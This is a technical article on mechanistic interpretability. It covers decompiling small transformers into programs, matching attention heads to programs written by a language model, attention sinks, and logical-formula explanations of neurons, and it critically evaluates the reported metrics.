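|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | select | pos as both query and key | Shifted diagonal |
| 2 | a1 | aggregate | token, weighted by s1 | |
| 3 | s2 | select | token as query, a1 as key | Diagonal for ordinary tokens, start marker for special markers |
| 4 | a2 | aggregate | token, weighted by s2 | |
| 5 | logits1 | project | a2 | Diagonal for ordinary tokens, zeros for special markers |
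| 6 | logits2 | project | no variable | Learned bias |
| 7 | prediction | softmax | sum of logits1 and logits2 | |

It has no MLP, and every matrix in it comes from the library. The only learned numbers left are in the bias on line 6.

Suppose the input is 1 3 4 2, between a start marker and a separator. Line 1 uses the shifted diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it, and line 2 retrieves the token there. The variable a1 now holds the previous token at each position. At the position of the 3 it holds 1, at the 4 it holds 3, at the 2 it holds 4, and at the separator it holds 2.

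Line 3 compares the current token with a1 at every earlier position. If the model has just produced a 1, a1 matches it only at the position of the 3. Line 4 retrieves the 3, and line 5 passes it to the logits through a diagonal matrix. The same steps then lead from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 2. Interpretability researchers call this two-step pattern an induction head.

The first and last symbols need special treatment. The separator has no copied token to look up, so the special part of line 3 selects positions where a1 holds the start marker. These are the position of the first token, 1, and the position of the start marker itself, which has no predecessor and can attend only to itself. The variable a2 is therefore half 1 and half start marker. Line 5 assigns zeros to the special markers, so only the 1 contributes to the logits.

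After the final 2, the lookup finds the separator, because the token before it is 2. Line 5 ignores the separator as well, and logits1 is zero for every token. The small bias on line 6, which favors the end marker, then determines the prediction.

The trace also shows why no token may repeat. If the token 3 occurred twice in the input, line 3 would select the positions after both occurrences, and a2 would mix two different continuations.

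Huang and colleagues also extracted a version of this program with rounded matrices but no primitives. It has the same diagonals, with entries in the position matrix ranging from about −300 to 200. The primitives make the pattern easier to recognize by removing the irregularities around the diagonals, but a reader could have found it in the rounded matrices.

### When nothing in the library fits

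If an MLP has no match, the search stops on every path from it to later MLPs. To test a primitive on a later MLP, the researchers need that MLP's input as a readable variable, but input from an unmatched MLP exists only in the coordinates of the residual stream.

When an MLP matches no function in the library, the researchers record its inputs and trace what its output does later in the model. If the path leads to the prediction, they multiply the output by the matrices of any attention heads along it, then by the unembedding matrix. They run any later MLPs on the path unchanged, without explaining them separately. The result is a list of pairs showing, for example, which token frequencies went in and which next tokens became more likely.

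Huang and colleagues describe this as an adaptation of the logit lens, a common technique that applies the unembedding matrix directly to a model's intermediate state. Unlike the logit lens, the fallback includes effects that pass through later heads and MLPs.

If the path leads to an attention score instead, the researchers trace both the query and the key. They list the pairs of inputs that produce high scores, and group similar queries so that the list is short enough to read.

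The fallback works well for the model that recognizes brackets nested up to four deep, whose MLP lets the string end only when the brackets balance. The MLP's output goes directly to the logits, and from a table of inputs and outputs the researchers derived two further rules:

- An opening bracket is allowed if the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the frequency of the start marker.
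- A closing bracket is allowed if there have been more opening than closing brackets.

The start marker occurs once, so its frequency is one divided by the number of tokens so far. Comparing the other frequencies with this one recovers the counts, so the first rule becomes "fewer than four brackets are open" for a string of any length.

#### When the fallback misleads

The tracing assumes that each output of the unmatched MLP reaches the next MLP undiluted. This assumption fails if an attention head between them averages the outputs of several positions, because applying an MLP to an average doesn't give the average of its separate results. Suppose the later MLP computes max(0, x − 1) and the head averages the values 0 and 2. The MLP then receives 1 and outputs max(0, 1 − 1) = 0. Tracing the two values separately gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5.

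The fallback is therefore reliable if every head between the first unmatched MLP and the last MLP on the path attends to a single position. Heads after the last MLP don't need to meet this condition, because everything from there on is linear. The researchers' software warns the user when the condition doesn't hold.

#### Sorting

The sorting program is as short as the copying program, but the library contributed almost nothing to it:

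| Line | Result | Operation | Reads | Matrix or function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | select | token as both query and key | Learned matrix A |
| 2 | a1 | aggregate | token, weighted by s1 | |
| 3 | new_a1 | element_wise_op | a1 | Unmatched MLP |
| 4 | logits1 | project | new_a1 | Diagonal |
| 5 | prediction | softmax | logits1 | |

In *Decompiling Transformers*, the web page that accompanies the paper, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues attribute most of the sorting to line 1. For the input 10 15 4 9, the separator attends mainly to the smallest number, 4. The 4 then attends mainly to 9, the 9 to 10 and the 10 to 15. The scores in A are highest for keys just above the query and fall off from there.

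None of the matrix primitives can do the same. A shifted diagonal picks out a key at a fixed distance from the query, but the next number in a list may be one higher or fifty higher. A ramp favors the same keys for every query. A matrix for the rule "the smallest number larger than the current one" would be easy to write down, but the library doesn't include one.

The MLP on line 3 acts like harden except at the end of the list, where its input is diffuse and it promotes the end marker. Harden would pick the largest entry there, and if that entry is a number, the program would add a wrong number to the sorted list.

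Is-pure seems better suited to this, because C could translate its extra entry into the end marker. But its lowest threshold is 0.7, and the paper's sample inputs include mixtures whose largest entries are 0.63 and 0.56, which is-pure would treat as having no dominant token. This is probably why neither primitive passed, and a lower threshold might have been enough.

One of the counting models has an MLP that resembles harden over only part of its range. Given two numbers, the model has to list every number from the first to the second. The MLP clearly hardens its input for small numbers such as 1 and 10, but the researchers saw no clear effect at 100. They attribute this to the attention head before the MLP, whose output is heavily skewed toward large numbers.

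The fallback expresses the MLP's output as one number per token. The matrix on line 4 of the sorting program, which passes that output to the logits, is therefore diagonal by construction, so it is not a match in the usual sense.

### How much the library replaced

The share of a program that Huang and colleagues could replace varied widely, with the copying and sorting programs near the two extremes. In the two-layer program that finds the more common bit in three interleaved strings, one of the five select matrices and none of the eight project matrices come from the library.

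The number of matches understates how readable the programs are, because some matrices are easy to understand without matching a primitive. In the counting models, a project matrix maps each number to the next one (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on). Readers can see that it adds one, but it has no primitive because the list for project matrices contains no shifted diagonal. For the formal language made up of one or more a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, the project matrix is a small table of which letters may follow which.

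The library matters more for MLPs than for weight matrices, because a researcher can print and read an unmatched matrix but has to infer what an unmatched MLP computes from samples of its behavior.

Some programs also became noticeably less accurate. Match accuracy in percent, before and after replacement and simplification, was:

| Program | After pruning | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character, one layer | 98 | 99 |
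| Most frequent character, four layers | 98 | 100 |
| More common bit | 100 | 100 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings, two layers | 92 | 80 |
| Counting, first model | 90 | 92 |
| Counting, second model | 94 | 86 |
| Sorting | 95 | 90 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 94 | 91 |
| Zeros, ones, zeros, ones (any number of each) | 100 | 98 |

Replacement sometimes brought the program closer to the model. The models that find the most frequent character are nearly perfect at their task, and a program with an exact diagonal matrix seems to match them better than one with the slightly irregular matrix left after pruning.

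The second counting program lost eight points of match accuracy, about the most the rules permit. The matrices may be simplified until match accuracy falls to 91 percent of its earlier value, which for this program means from 94 to 85.5. In the sorting program, the MLP did not change, so the five-point loss almost certainly comes from simplifying the matrix A.

The program for interleaved strings agrees with the model on only four inputs in five, below even the limit for simplification, which would have been about 84 percent. Its accuracy on the task itself fell from 89 to 77 percent. The program is 20 lines long, and two of its MLP operations have matches, is-pure and 0/1-balanced, which both help determine when the answer ends. Since an MLP match requires 90 percent, most of the loss probably came later, when the researchers replaced and simplified the matrices. They obtained a simpler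 and more accurate program from a four-layer model trained on the same task.

Huang and colleagues apply their 90 percent standard for a successful decompilation to the pruned program, before making any of these replacements. The pruned versions of the interleaved program and the second counting program are faithful to their models by that standard, but the more readable versions printed in the paper are not.

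## Matching attention heads to programs written by a language model

Huang and colleagues can decompile only small transformers that work without the nonlinear part of layer normalization. For language models with hundreds of heads, researchers have tried to explain only each head's attention matrix, whose rows and columns already correspond to tokens, and leave the rest of the model as it is.

### Scoring heads against fixed patterns

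The simplest library for attention matrices is a short list of fixed patterns. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that four of BERT's heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next one.

The *transformer_lens.head_detector module* in TransformerLens, an open-source software library, automates such comparisons for the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction patterns. Each pattern is a matrix with a 1 wherever an ideal head of that type would attend and a 0 everywhere else. In "the cat saw the", the last token attends to "saw" under the previous-token pattern, to the first "the" under the duplicate-token pattern, and to "cat", the token that followed the first "the", under the induction pattern.

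The default score is the share of a head's attention that falls on the ones in the program's matrix. It ignores how the head divides its attention among them, so a split of 20 to 80 between two marked tokens counts the same as an even split. An alternative score subtracts the average absolute difference between the head's matrix and the program's from 1, which rewards matching the exact weights. The user can also exclude the first token of the text, which often receives most of a head's attention. For a head that gives 95 percent to the first token, 4 percent to the previous token and 1 percent to others, this raises the score on the previous-token pattern from 0.04 to 0.8.

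Matching heads to fixed patterns identifies some of them very reliably. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ran Llama-3-8B on repeated random sequences, where grammar and meaning can't guide attention, and measured how much each head attends from a token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. Some heads scored as high as 0.98, but only about 3 percent of the model's 1,024 heads reached 0.3.

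A good score can also be ambiguous. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) looked for heads that link verbs to their subjects or nouns to pronouns, but the candidate heads it found mostly attend to neighboring tokens. Related words are often adjacent in English, so ordinary sentences may not show whether a head follows grammar or position.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) went beyond scoring and replaced learned heads in a translation model with seven fixed patterns chosen in advance, such as "previous token". This tests whether simple patterns are good enough for translation, not whether a head in an ordinarily trained model follows one.

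Hayes, Li and Andreas also began with a hand-written library. Their 2025 project page, *ViewLLM*, has Python functions for attending to the next token, to grammatically related words and to upcoming punctuation, and code that fits a weighted sum of several functions to one head. It also describes a plan to have a language model write more functions for the heads that fit badly. Their 2026 paper automates the writing, but matches each head to a single program instead of a weighted sum.

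### How the programs are written and scored

The method of Hayes and colleagues has five steps for each head:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simply worded stories, and record the head's attention matrices.
2. Keep the largest 2.5 percent of the attention weights and list them, with their tokens, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask a language model for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix.
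4. Run the function on sample sentences and compare its matrices with the real ones. A function that doesn't run gets the worst possible score.
5. Show the language model the sentences where the function did best and worst, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version does better on sentences held back for this purpose.

The prompt for one head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small includes the sentence '"He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile.' Every token in that sentence gives at least 96 percent of its attention to itself, and the few other links are tiny, such as 2.2 percent from the final period to the exclamation mark. The suggested patterns to look for are positional, grammatical or a mixture of the two. Each row of the function's attention matrix must sum to 1, and no token may attend to later tokens. The function may use the software packages spaCy and NLTK for grammatical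 analysis.

While the programs are being developed, the researchers rank them by Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions by measuring how far each is from their average. For the final results they switch to IoU:

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here A is the head's attention matrix, Â is the program's, and both sums run over all cells. In a two-token text, the first token of a left-to-right model can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0). If the head's second row is (0.8, 0.2), a program that always attends to the first token returns (1, 0) for that row. The smaller values in each cell sum to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the larger ones to 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the IoU is 0.82. A program that spreads attention evenly returns (0.5, 0.5) for the second row and scores 1.7 / 2.3 = 0.74. "Attend to the previous token" and "attend to the first token" give the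 same matrix here, so distinguishing them requires a longer text.

IoU is usually lower than the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. Because every row sums to 1, that share is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). It is 90 percent for the first program in the example, and an IoU of 0.6 corresponds to 75 percent.

### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to every head in BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2 Small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3.2-3B (672). The final library has one program per head, 1,664 in all. According to the paper's latest version (October 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for about $150, or roughly nine cents per head. GPT-4o also wrote programs, according to an appendix. The abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs, which is hard to reconcile with a library of 1,664.

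After writing the programs, the researchers pooled them and looked for the best fit to each head, whichever head a program was originally for. The main text and the appendix give different averages for these best fits:

| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Head's own program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
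| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | – | – |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-2's average for correctly placed attention is about 82 percent by one figure and 76 percent by the other, so the overall result holds. The claim that larger models are easier to fit is less well supported. Both sets of figures rise from GPT-2 to TinyLlama, but the appendix calls the scores for Llama-3.2-3B "generally moderate" compared with the high-confidence matches in GPT-2, which contradicts the main text's averages.

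In every model, the best programs beat three baselines: attending to a random token in each row, sending all attention to one random column, and spreading attention evenly. BERT was the hardest to fit. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to its training task, which requires context from both sides of a missing word, whereas a left-to-right head has fewer positions to choose from. Some programs also produce patterns that the head lacks. For example, one BERT program produces a matrix with a strong diagonal, meaning that tokens attend to themselves, but the real matrix has no such diagonal.

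No other group appears to have published a replication or an extension by early December 2026, so the evidence for the method comes from this one paper.

### Most heads match a program written for another head

For 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, the best program in the pool was one written for a different head. The program written for the head itself was best for six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama. If each head had been assigned a random program from those written for its own model, about one head per model would have received its own. In TinyLlama, therefore, programs were not visibly more likely than chance to be the best match for the heads they were written for.

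These percentages somewhat exaggerate the failure. A pool with dozens of slightly different versions of "attend to the first token" will produce many near-ties, and a head's own program could narrowly lose most of them. The average scores are better evidence. In TinyLlama, the programs written for particular heads put about 44 percent of the attention in the right place, compared with about 80 percent for the best programs from the pool.

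The likely reason is that the language model is given only the strongest weights from a few sentences and has to guess the rest of the matrix. The search over the pool uses whole matrices, so it can correct bad guesses. The language model is therefore more useful for writing libraries of programs than for interpreting individual heads. Searching the pool also takes little compute. A program's output depends only on the text, so each program needs to run only once per sentence to be compared with every head in the model.

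Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. This supports the approach of Huang and colleagues, who use one short list for all the components of a model. But reusing programs across heads has two drawbacks. When a program is chosen from hundreds of candidates because it scored highest, part of its score is due to luck, unless the final measurement uses text that wasn't used to select it. The comments in its code also describe the head it was originally written for.

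### Running the model with programs in place of attention

In the substitution test, the researchers replace the heads' attention matrices with the programs' outputs, starting with the heads the programs fit best. As they replace more heads, they measure perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss on a text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. They report that replacing 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent. When they used a simple positional pattern instead of the programs, replacing only 5 percent of the heads raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000 percent.

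Pairs of heads and programs with higher IoU tended to have smaller rises in perplexity, and the rank correlation between the two measures was stronger than 0.9 in magnitude in every model. But the test texts came from TinyStories, the same collection that the programs were based on.

The researchers then tried six multiple-choice benchmarks on science, everyday physics and common sense. Accuracy stayed roughly level until they replaced 30 to 40 percent of the heads. Each benchmark had 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss on any one benchmark would be hard to detect.

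As a control, Hayes and colleagues gave each replaced head a random program of the wrong type. They had a language model sort the programs into six categories, such as first-token and grammatical programs, and drew from a category other than the head's own. With 25 percent of the heads replaced, accuracy in percent, averaged over three random draws, was:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
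|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 27.7 |
| PIQA | 50 | 56.3 | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| SciQ | 25 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 32.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 37.0 | 36.2 | 36.8 |
| COPA | 50 | 52.7 | 55.3 | 52.3 |

With the "wrong" programs used in the control, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B do little better than guessing, so not just any tidy attention pattern works in these heads. The researchers wanted the categories to be distinct enough that the IoU between their average patterns stayed below 0.4, but they admit that none of the three models meets this threshold. The overlap probably makes the control less damaging than it should be, since some of the "wrong" programs must be partly right.

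#### Comparison with deleting heads

In any substitution test, a program may pass only because the head it replaces hardly matters, so it is important to compare replacing the head with deleting it. Hayes and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose at low replacement levels, and they suggest that this may resemble the effect of pruning.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, deleted the heads that attend most to the first token. Removing 25 percent of the heads lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks from 67.3 to 63.1 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 71.6 to 69.4 percent in Gemma-3-12B. A model can therefore still answer most of these questions without a quarter of its heads. It can also answer them when programs replace a quarter of its heads, but this is only weak evidence that the programs do what those heads did.

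Perplexity distinguishes the two cases better. The same deletions raised it by 167 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 34 percent in Gemma-3-12B, compared with the 16 percent that Hayes and colleagues report for programs. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the programs preserve something that deletion destroys.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss serious damage. When Sok and colleagues deleted 12.5 percent of the heads in Qwen3-4B, its multiple-choice average fell only from 64.9 to 64.3 percent, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that the model has to work out in writing, fell from 86.1 to 31.7 percent. Hayes and colleagues tested no tasks of this kind. Their conclusion that the method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30 to 40 percent of heads goes well beyond their evidence.

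### Heads that attend to the first token

First-token programs fit a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2, and a few recurring programs dominate nearly every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Attention to the first token is very common in language models, and researchers call that token an attention sink. Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than other tokens' value vectors. A head that gives the first token nearly all the weight therefore adds little to the residual stream.

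In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attending to the first token helps stop a deep model from blending the information at different positions until they become hard to tell apart. They examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head has almost no effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

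A program that always attends to the first token would fit this head very well but miss the only thing the head does. In a text of 20 tokens with one apostrophe, the program would be right in 19 of 20 rows, for an IoU of 19/21, or 0.90. The researchers would replace such a head early, and the model would hardly change on texts with few apostrophes. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the heads they group together mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else.

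First-token heads also complicate the control with wrong programs. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, intervened on sinks with very small value vectors in vision transformers. Setting the value vector to zero made almost no difference, but moving attention away from the sink was disruptive because the head then wrote ordinary value vectors into the residual stream. If language models behave the same way, a head that contributes nothing would pass with a first-token program and fail with a program of any other category. The near-guessing scores in the table could then arise even if deleting many of those heads would do no harm.

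Attention to the first token may also explain why IoU rises with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models have narrower and simpler roles. But Barbero and colleagues found that the share of heads giving at least 80 percent of their attention to the first token rises from 46 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Hayes and colleagues did not study these models, but if smaller models follow the same trend, the average fit would improve with size simply because more heads attend mostly to the first token, which is the easiest pattern to describe.

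Some heads that attend mainly to the first token still affect the model's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads that gave similar amounts of attention to sinks and found that performance improved in some cases and worsened in others. The size of a head's output is a better guide to whether the head is inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al., 2025) tested 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models, including Llama-3.2-3B. On average, more than 12 percent of heads, chosen separately for each input, could have their outputs set to zero while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1 percent of the original. In most of the models, the best criterion was a small average output relative to other heads in the same layer.

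Excluding the first token from the IoU, as TransformerLens allows when comparing heads with fixed patterns, would show how well the programs describe the rest of a head's attention. Reporting results separately for heads with large outputs would show how many of the well-fitted heads matter.

### What the attention pattern leaves out

Even a program that perfectly reproduces a head's attention matrix explains only which tokens the head attends to. In the heads that Hayes and colleagues replaced, the model's own learned matrices still computed the values and wrote the result into the residual stream.

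*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by where they attend and by their output, which makes the model more likely to predict the attended token next. Another head could have the same attention matrix but a different output, so matching the attention matrix alone can't show that a head is an induction head.

Fesser and colleagues found this kind of difference among the sinks in DINOv2 Giant, a large vision transformer. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size, so the heads attending to them had almost no output. Others had value vectors of normal size, and the heads attending to them broadcast nearly the same vector to every position. One program could match both kinds of head equally well, despite their different effects.

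Giving programs only the text also makes some heads hard to describe. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, that behaves like an induction head but matches sounds instead of identical tokens. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently to predict another line break. The usual induction score misses this because it counts only exact repeats. A Python function could describe this head, but only with access to pronunciations.

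Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of the "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A program that takes only the text as input would also have to reproduce the earlier head's work and include information about which country the charity is in.

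Short programs can also miss unexpected boundaries in a head's behavior. A third head links the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" back to "1" in "1776". Luger and colleagues found that it attends strongly only for years up to 1986, whereas the obvious rule would cover every year from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them all the same way.

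## Matching neurons to logical combinations of concepts

A neuron is easier to match than an attention head because its output on a given input is a single number. The oldest branch of the approach reduces that number to a yes if the neuron is strongly active and a no otherwise. Each candidate function is then a yes/no question about the input, such as "does this pixel show water?" Most of this work is on convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. A "neuron" here is one filter, which produces a grid of activations, one for each location in the image.

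### One concept per neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took their library from Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colors. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each neuron, the method has four steps:

1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of locations across all the images.
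2. Enlarge each activation grid to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that level.
3. Compute the IoU of the marked pixels and each concept's pixels, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either.
4. Give the neuron the label of the best concept if its IoU is above 0.04.

The first step limits how high the IoU can go, so a cutoff of 0.04 is less lenient than it sounds. If a concept covers 5 percent of all pixels and the neuron's marks cover 0.5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.10, even if every marked pixel lies inside the concept.

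Bau and colleagues labeled neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Human raters accepted 71 percent of these labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. The researchers then applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 neurons, which preserves all the information in the layer. The rotated directions matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, so the original neurons were far more interpretable than arbitrary directions.

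*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to compare IoU with simpler scores. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron responds to the first three. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" has 2/3 and "animal" has 3/6. The share of the pictures that activate the neuron that also show the concept would be 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron would be 1 for both "pet" and "dog".

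They then tested 18 metrics by randomly deleting half of a correct concept's labels, or by adding as many false labels as there were true ones. IoU was one of only five whose scores reliably fell in both cases. But on neurons with a known concept, correlation with the raw activations was better than IoU at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that reducing activations to yes or no discards useful information.

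### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

If the library in the example had no entry for "pet", the formula "dog OR cat" would still get a perfect score. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such formulas in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to classify scenes. For one neuron, the best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, and the best formula they found with ten concepts scores 0.17. This formula combines bullrings with pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excludes football fields, so the neuron evidently detects sports fields in general.

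Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Even 0.099 is a loose fit, because if a formula and a neuron mark the same number of pixels, only 18 percent of the pixels marked by one are also marked by the other.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 percent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. The rest responded to at least some unrelated things. The formula doesn't always make it obvious what the concepts have in common. For example, the images show that the neuron matched to "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which have no label in Broden.

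They also studied a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Here the concepts are mostly whether a given word or part of speech appears in one of the sentences. IoU was still rising when formulas reached 30 concepts. Many neurons implement crude shortcuts, such as predicting contradiction when the hypothesis contains the word "nobody". When neurons with well-fitting formulas were active, this model was less accurate, whereas the image classifier was more accurate.

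One language neuron has a formula with an IoU of 0.59, but Mu and Andreas call the neuron's role unclear. The formula is true of any sentence pair whose premise contains a noun, unless the hypothesis contains "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". If a neuron is active on 59 percent of inputs, a candidate that is true of every input would also score 0.59. A high IoU is therefore weak evidence that a formula explains a neuron that is active on most inputs.

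### How many formulas there are

Suppose the library has K concepts, and a formula can add a concept with OR, AND or AND NOT. A formula with L concepts starts with one of the K, and each further concept multiplies the number of possibilities by 3K. This gives about K(3K)^(L−1) formulas, including duplicates such as "dog OR cat" and "cat OR dog".

Mu and Andreas use beam search to avoid scoring them all. They score every single concept and keep the best ten. Then they attach every concept to each of these in all three ways, keep the ten best results and repeat. With 1,000 concepts, each step after the first scores about 30,000 formulas:

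| Length | Possible formulas | Scored by a beam of 10, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 million | 31,000 |
| 3 | 9 billion | 61,000 |
| 5 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 121,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10³⁴ | 271,000 |

#### Fitting by chance

The best formula with up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single concept, because single concepts are among the candidates. A higher IoU is therefore not enough to show that a neuron responds to a combination. As with the attention programs chosen from a large pool, part of the best formula's score may be due to chance.

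Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived a limit on this effect. With probability at least 1 − δ, the IoU measured on the sample differs from the true IoU, for every candidate, by no more than

√( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

Here |C| is the number of candidates, and n is the number of sample inputs on which the neuron is active or the candidate is true. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.023 for 1,000 candidates and 0.036 for 9 billion. Increasing the number of candidates by a factor of nine million raises the possible error by less than 60 percent, so a large search can still work if there is enough data.

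For all formulas of ten concepts, however, the limit is 0.064, which is more than the gain of 0.040 that Mu and Andreas found. Their gain may still be real, since the limit describes the worst case and n may have been larger. But n can't be the number of pixels, because the theorem assumes independent inputs and neighboring pixels are very similar. Scoring the finished formulas on new images is a more direct check, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend always evaluating on separate data.

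Explanations can do badly when tested on held-out text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes such a test on the neurons of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For one class of these neurons, written rules explained only 22 percent of one sample and 33 percent of another.

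*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same worry but works in the opposite direction, matching combinations of such features to human concepts. The combinations fit much better than single features, and combinations spread more widely across layers did not score systematically higher. The researchers conclude that the better fit reflects real structure and not the search procedure. Their check rules out one way the search could inflate the scores, but the best of many combinations can still beat the best single feature partly by luck.

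### Searching for the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula, because a two-concept formula that scores badly may score very well once a third concept is added. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduces a search that always finds the best formula of up to three concepts without scoring most of the possible formulas.

The method depends on two counts for each concept. Let I be the number of marked pixels that the concept covers and E the number of other pixels it covers. If the neuron has N marked pixels in total, then

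IoU = I / (N + E)

The counts for two concepts, A and B, limit the counts for any combination of them, so there is no need to compare the images pixel by pixel. S is the number of unmarked pixels:

| Formula | I is at most | E is at least |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | I(A) + I(B), or N if that is smaller | the larger of E(A) and E(B) |
| A AND B | the smaller of I(A) and I(B) | E(A) + E(B) − S, or 0 if that is negative |
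| A AND NOT B | the smaller of I(A) and N − I(B) | E(A) − E(B), or 0 if that is negative |

Dividing the largest possible I by the sum of N and the smallest possible E gives an upper bound on the IoU. Many pixels have only one label, and for these the result is exact because OR and AND NOT keep the pixels of A, and AND removes them.

Suppose a neuron has 100 marked pixels and formulas may have up to two concepts. "Bed OR pillow" covers 36 of the marked pixels and 20 unmarked ones, for an IoU of 36/120, or 0.30. "Lamp" covers 5 marked pixels, and no concept in the library covers more than 20. Any formula that starts with "lamp" can then cover at most 25 marked pixels, so its IoU is at most 25/100, or 0.25, even if it covers no unmarked pixels. With 1,000 concepts, the search can skip all 2,997 two-concept formulas that start with "lamp".

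La Rosa and Gilpin always extend the unfinished formula with the highest upper bound. They also compute lower bounds, and discard a formula as soon as its upper bound falls below the best lower bound found so far. This can't discard the best formula, because an upper bound is never below the true IoU. To save time, they first compute bounds from totals for the whole dataset, then calculate tighter bounds, image by image, only for formulas that still look promising.

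The guarantee covers only formulas that add one new concept at a time, from left to right. The formula "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)" does not have this form, so the search would not consider it, whatever the maximum formula length.

#### What the guarantee costs

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 neurons of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam of five for comparison. The times are in seconds per neuron:

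| Dataset | Concepts | Plain beam search | Beam search with the new bounds | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, no overlapping concepts | 25 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ADE20K, no overlapping concepts | 847 | 450 | 12 | 91 |
| Broden, many overlapping concepts | 1,198 | 5,929 | 123 | 5,768 |

With Broden, there are about 15.4 billion formulas. On average, the optimal search computed bounds for 128 million of them and the exact IoU of only 47. Scoring every formula at the speed of the plain beam search would take more than 50 years per neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin give a much larger figure, about 400 million hours, but they seem to have counted each elementary operation as a formula.

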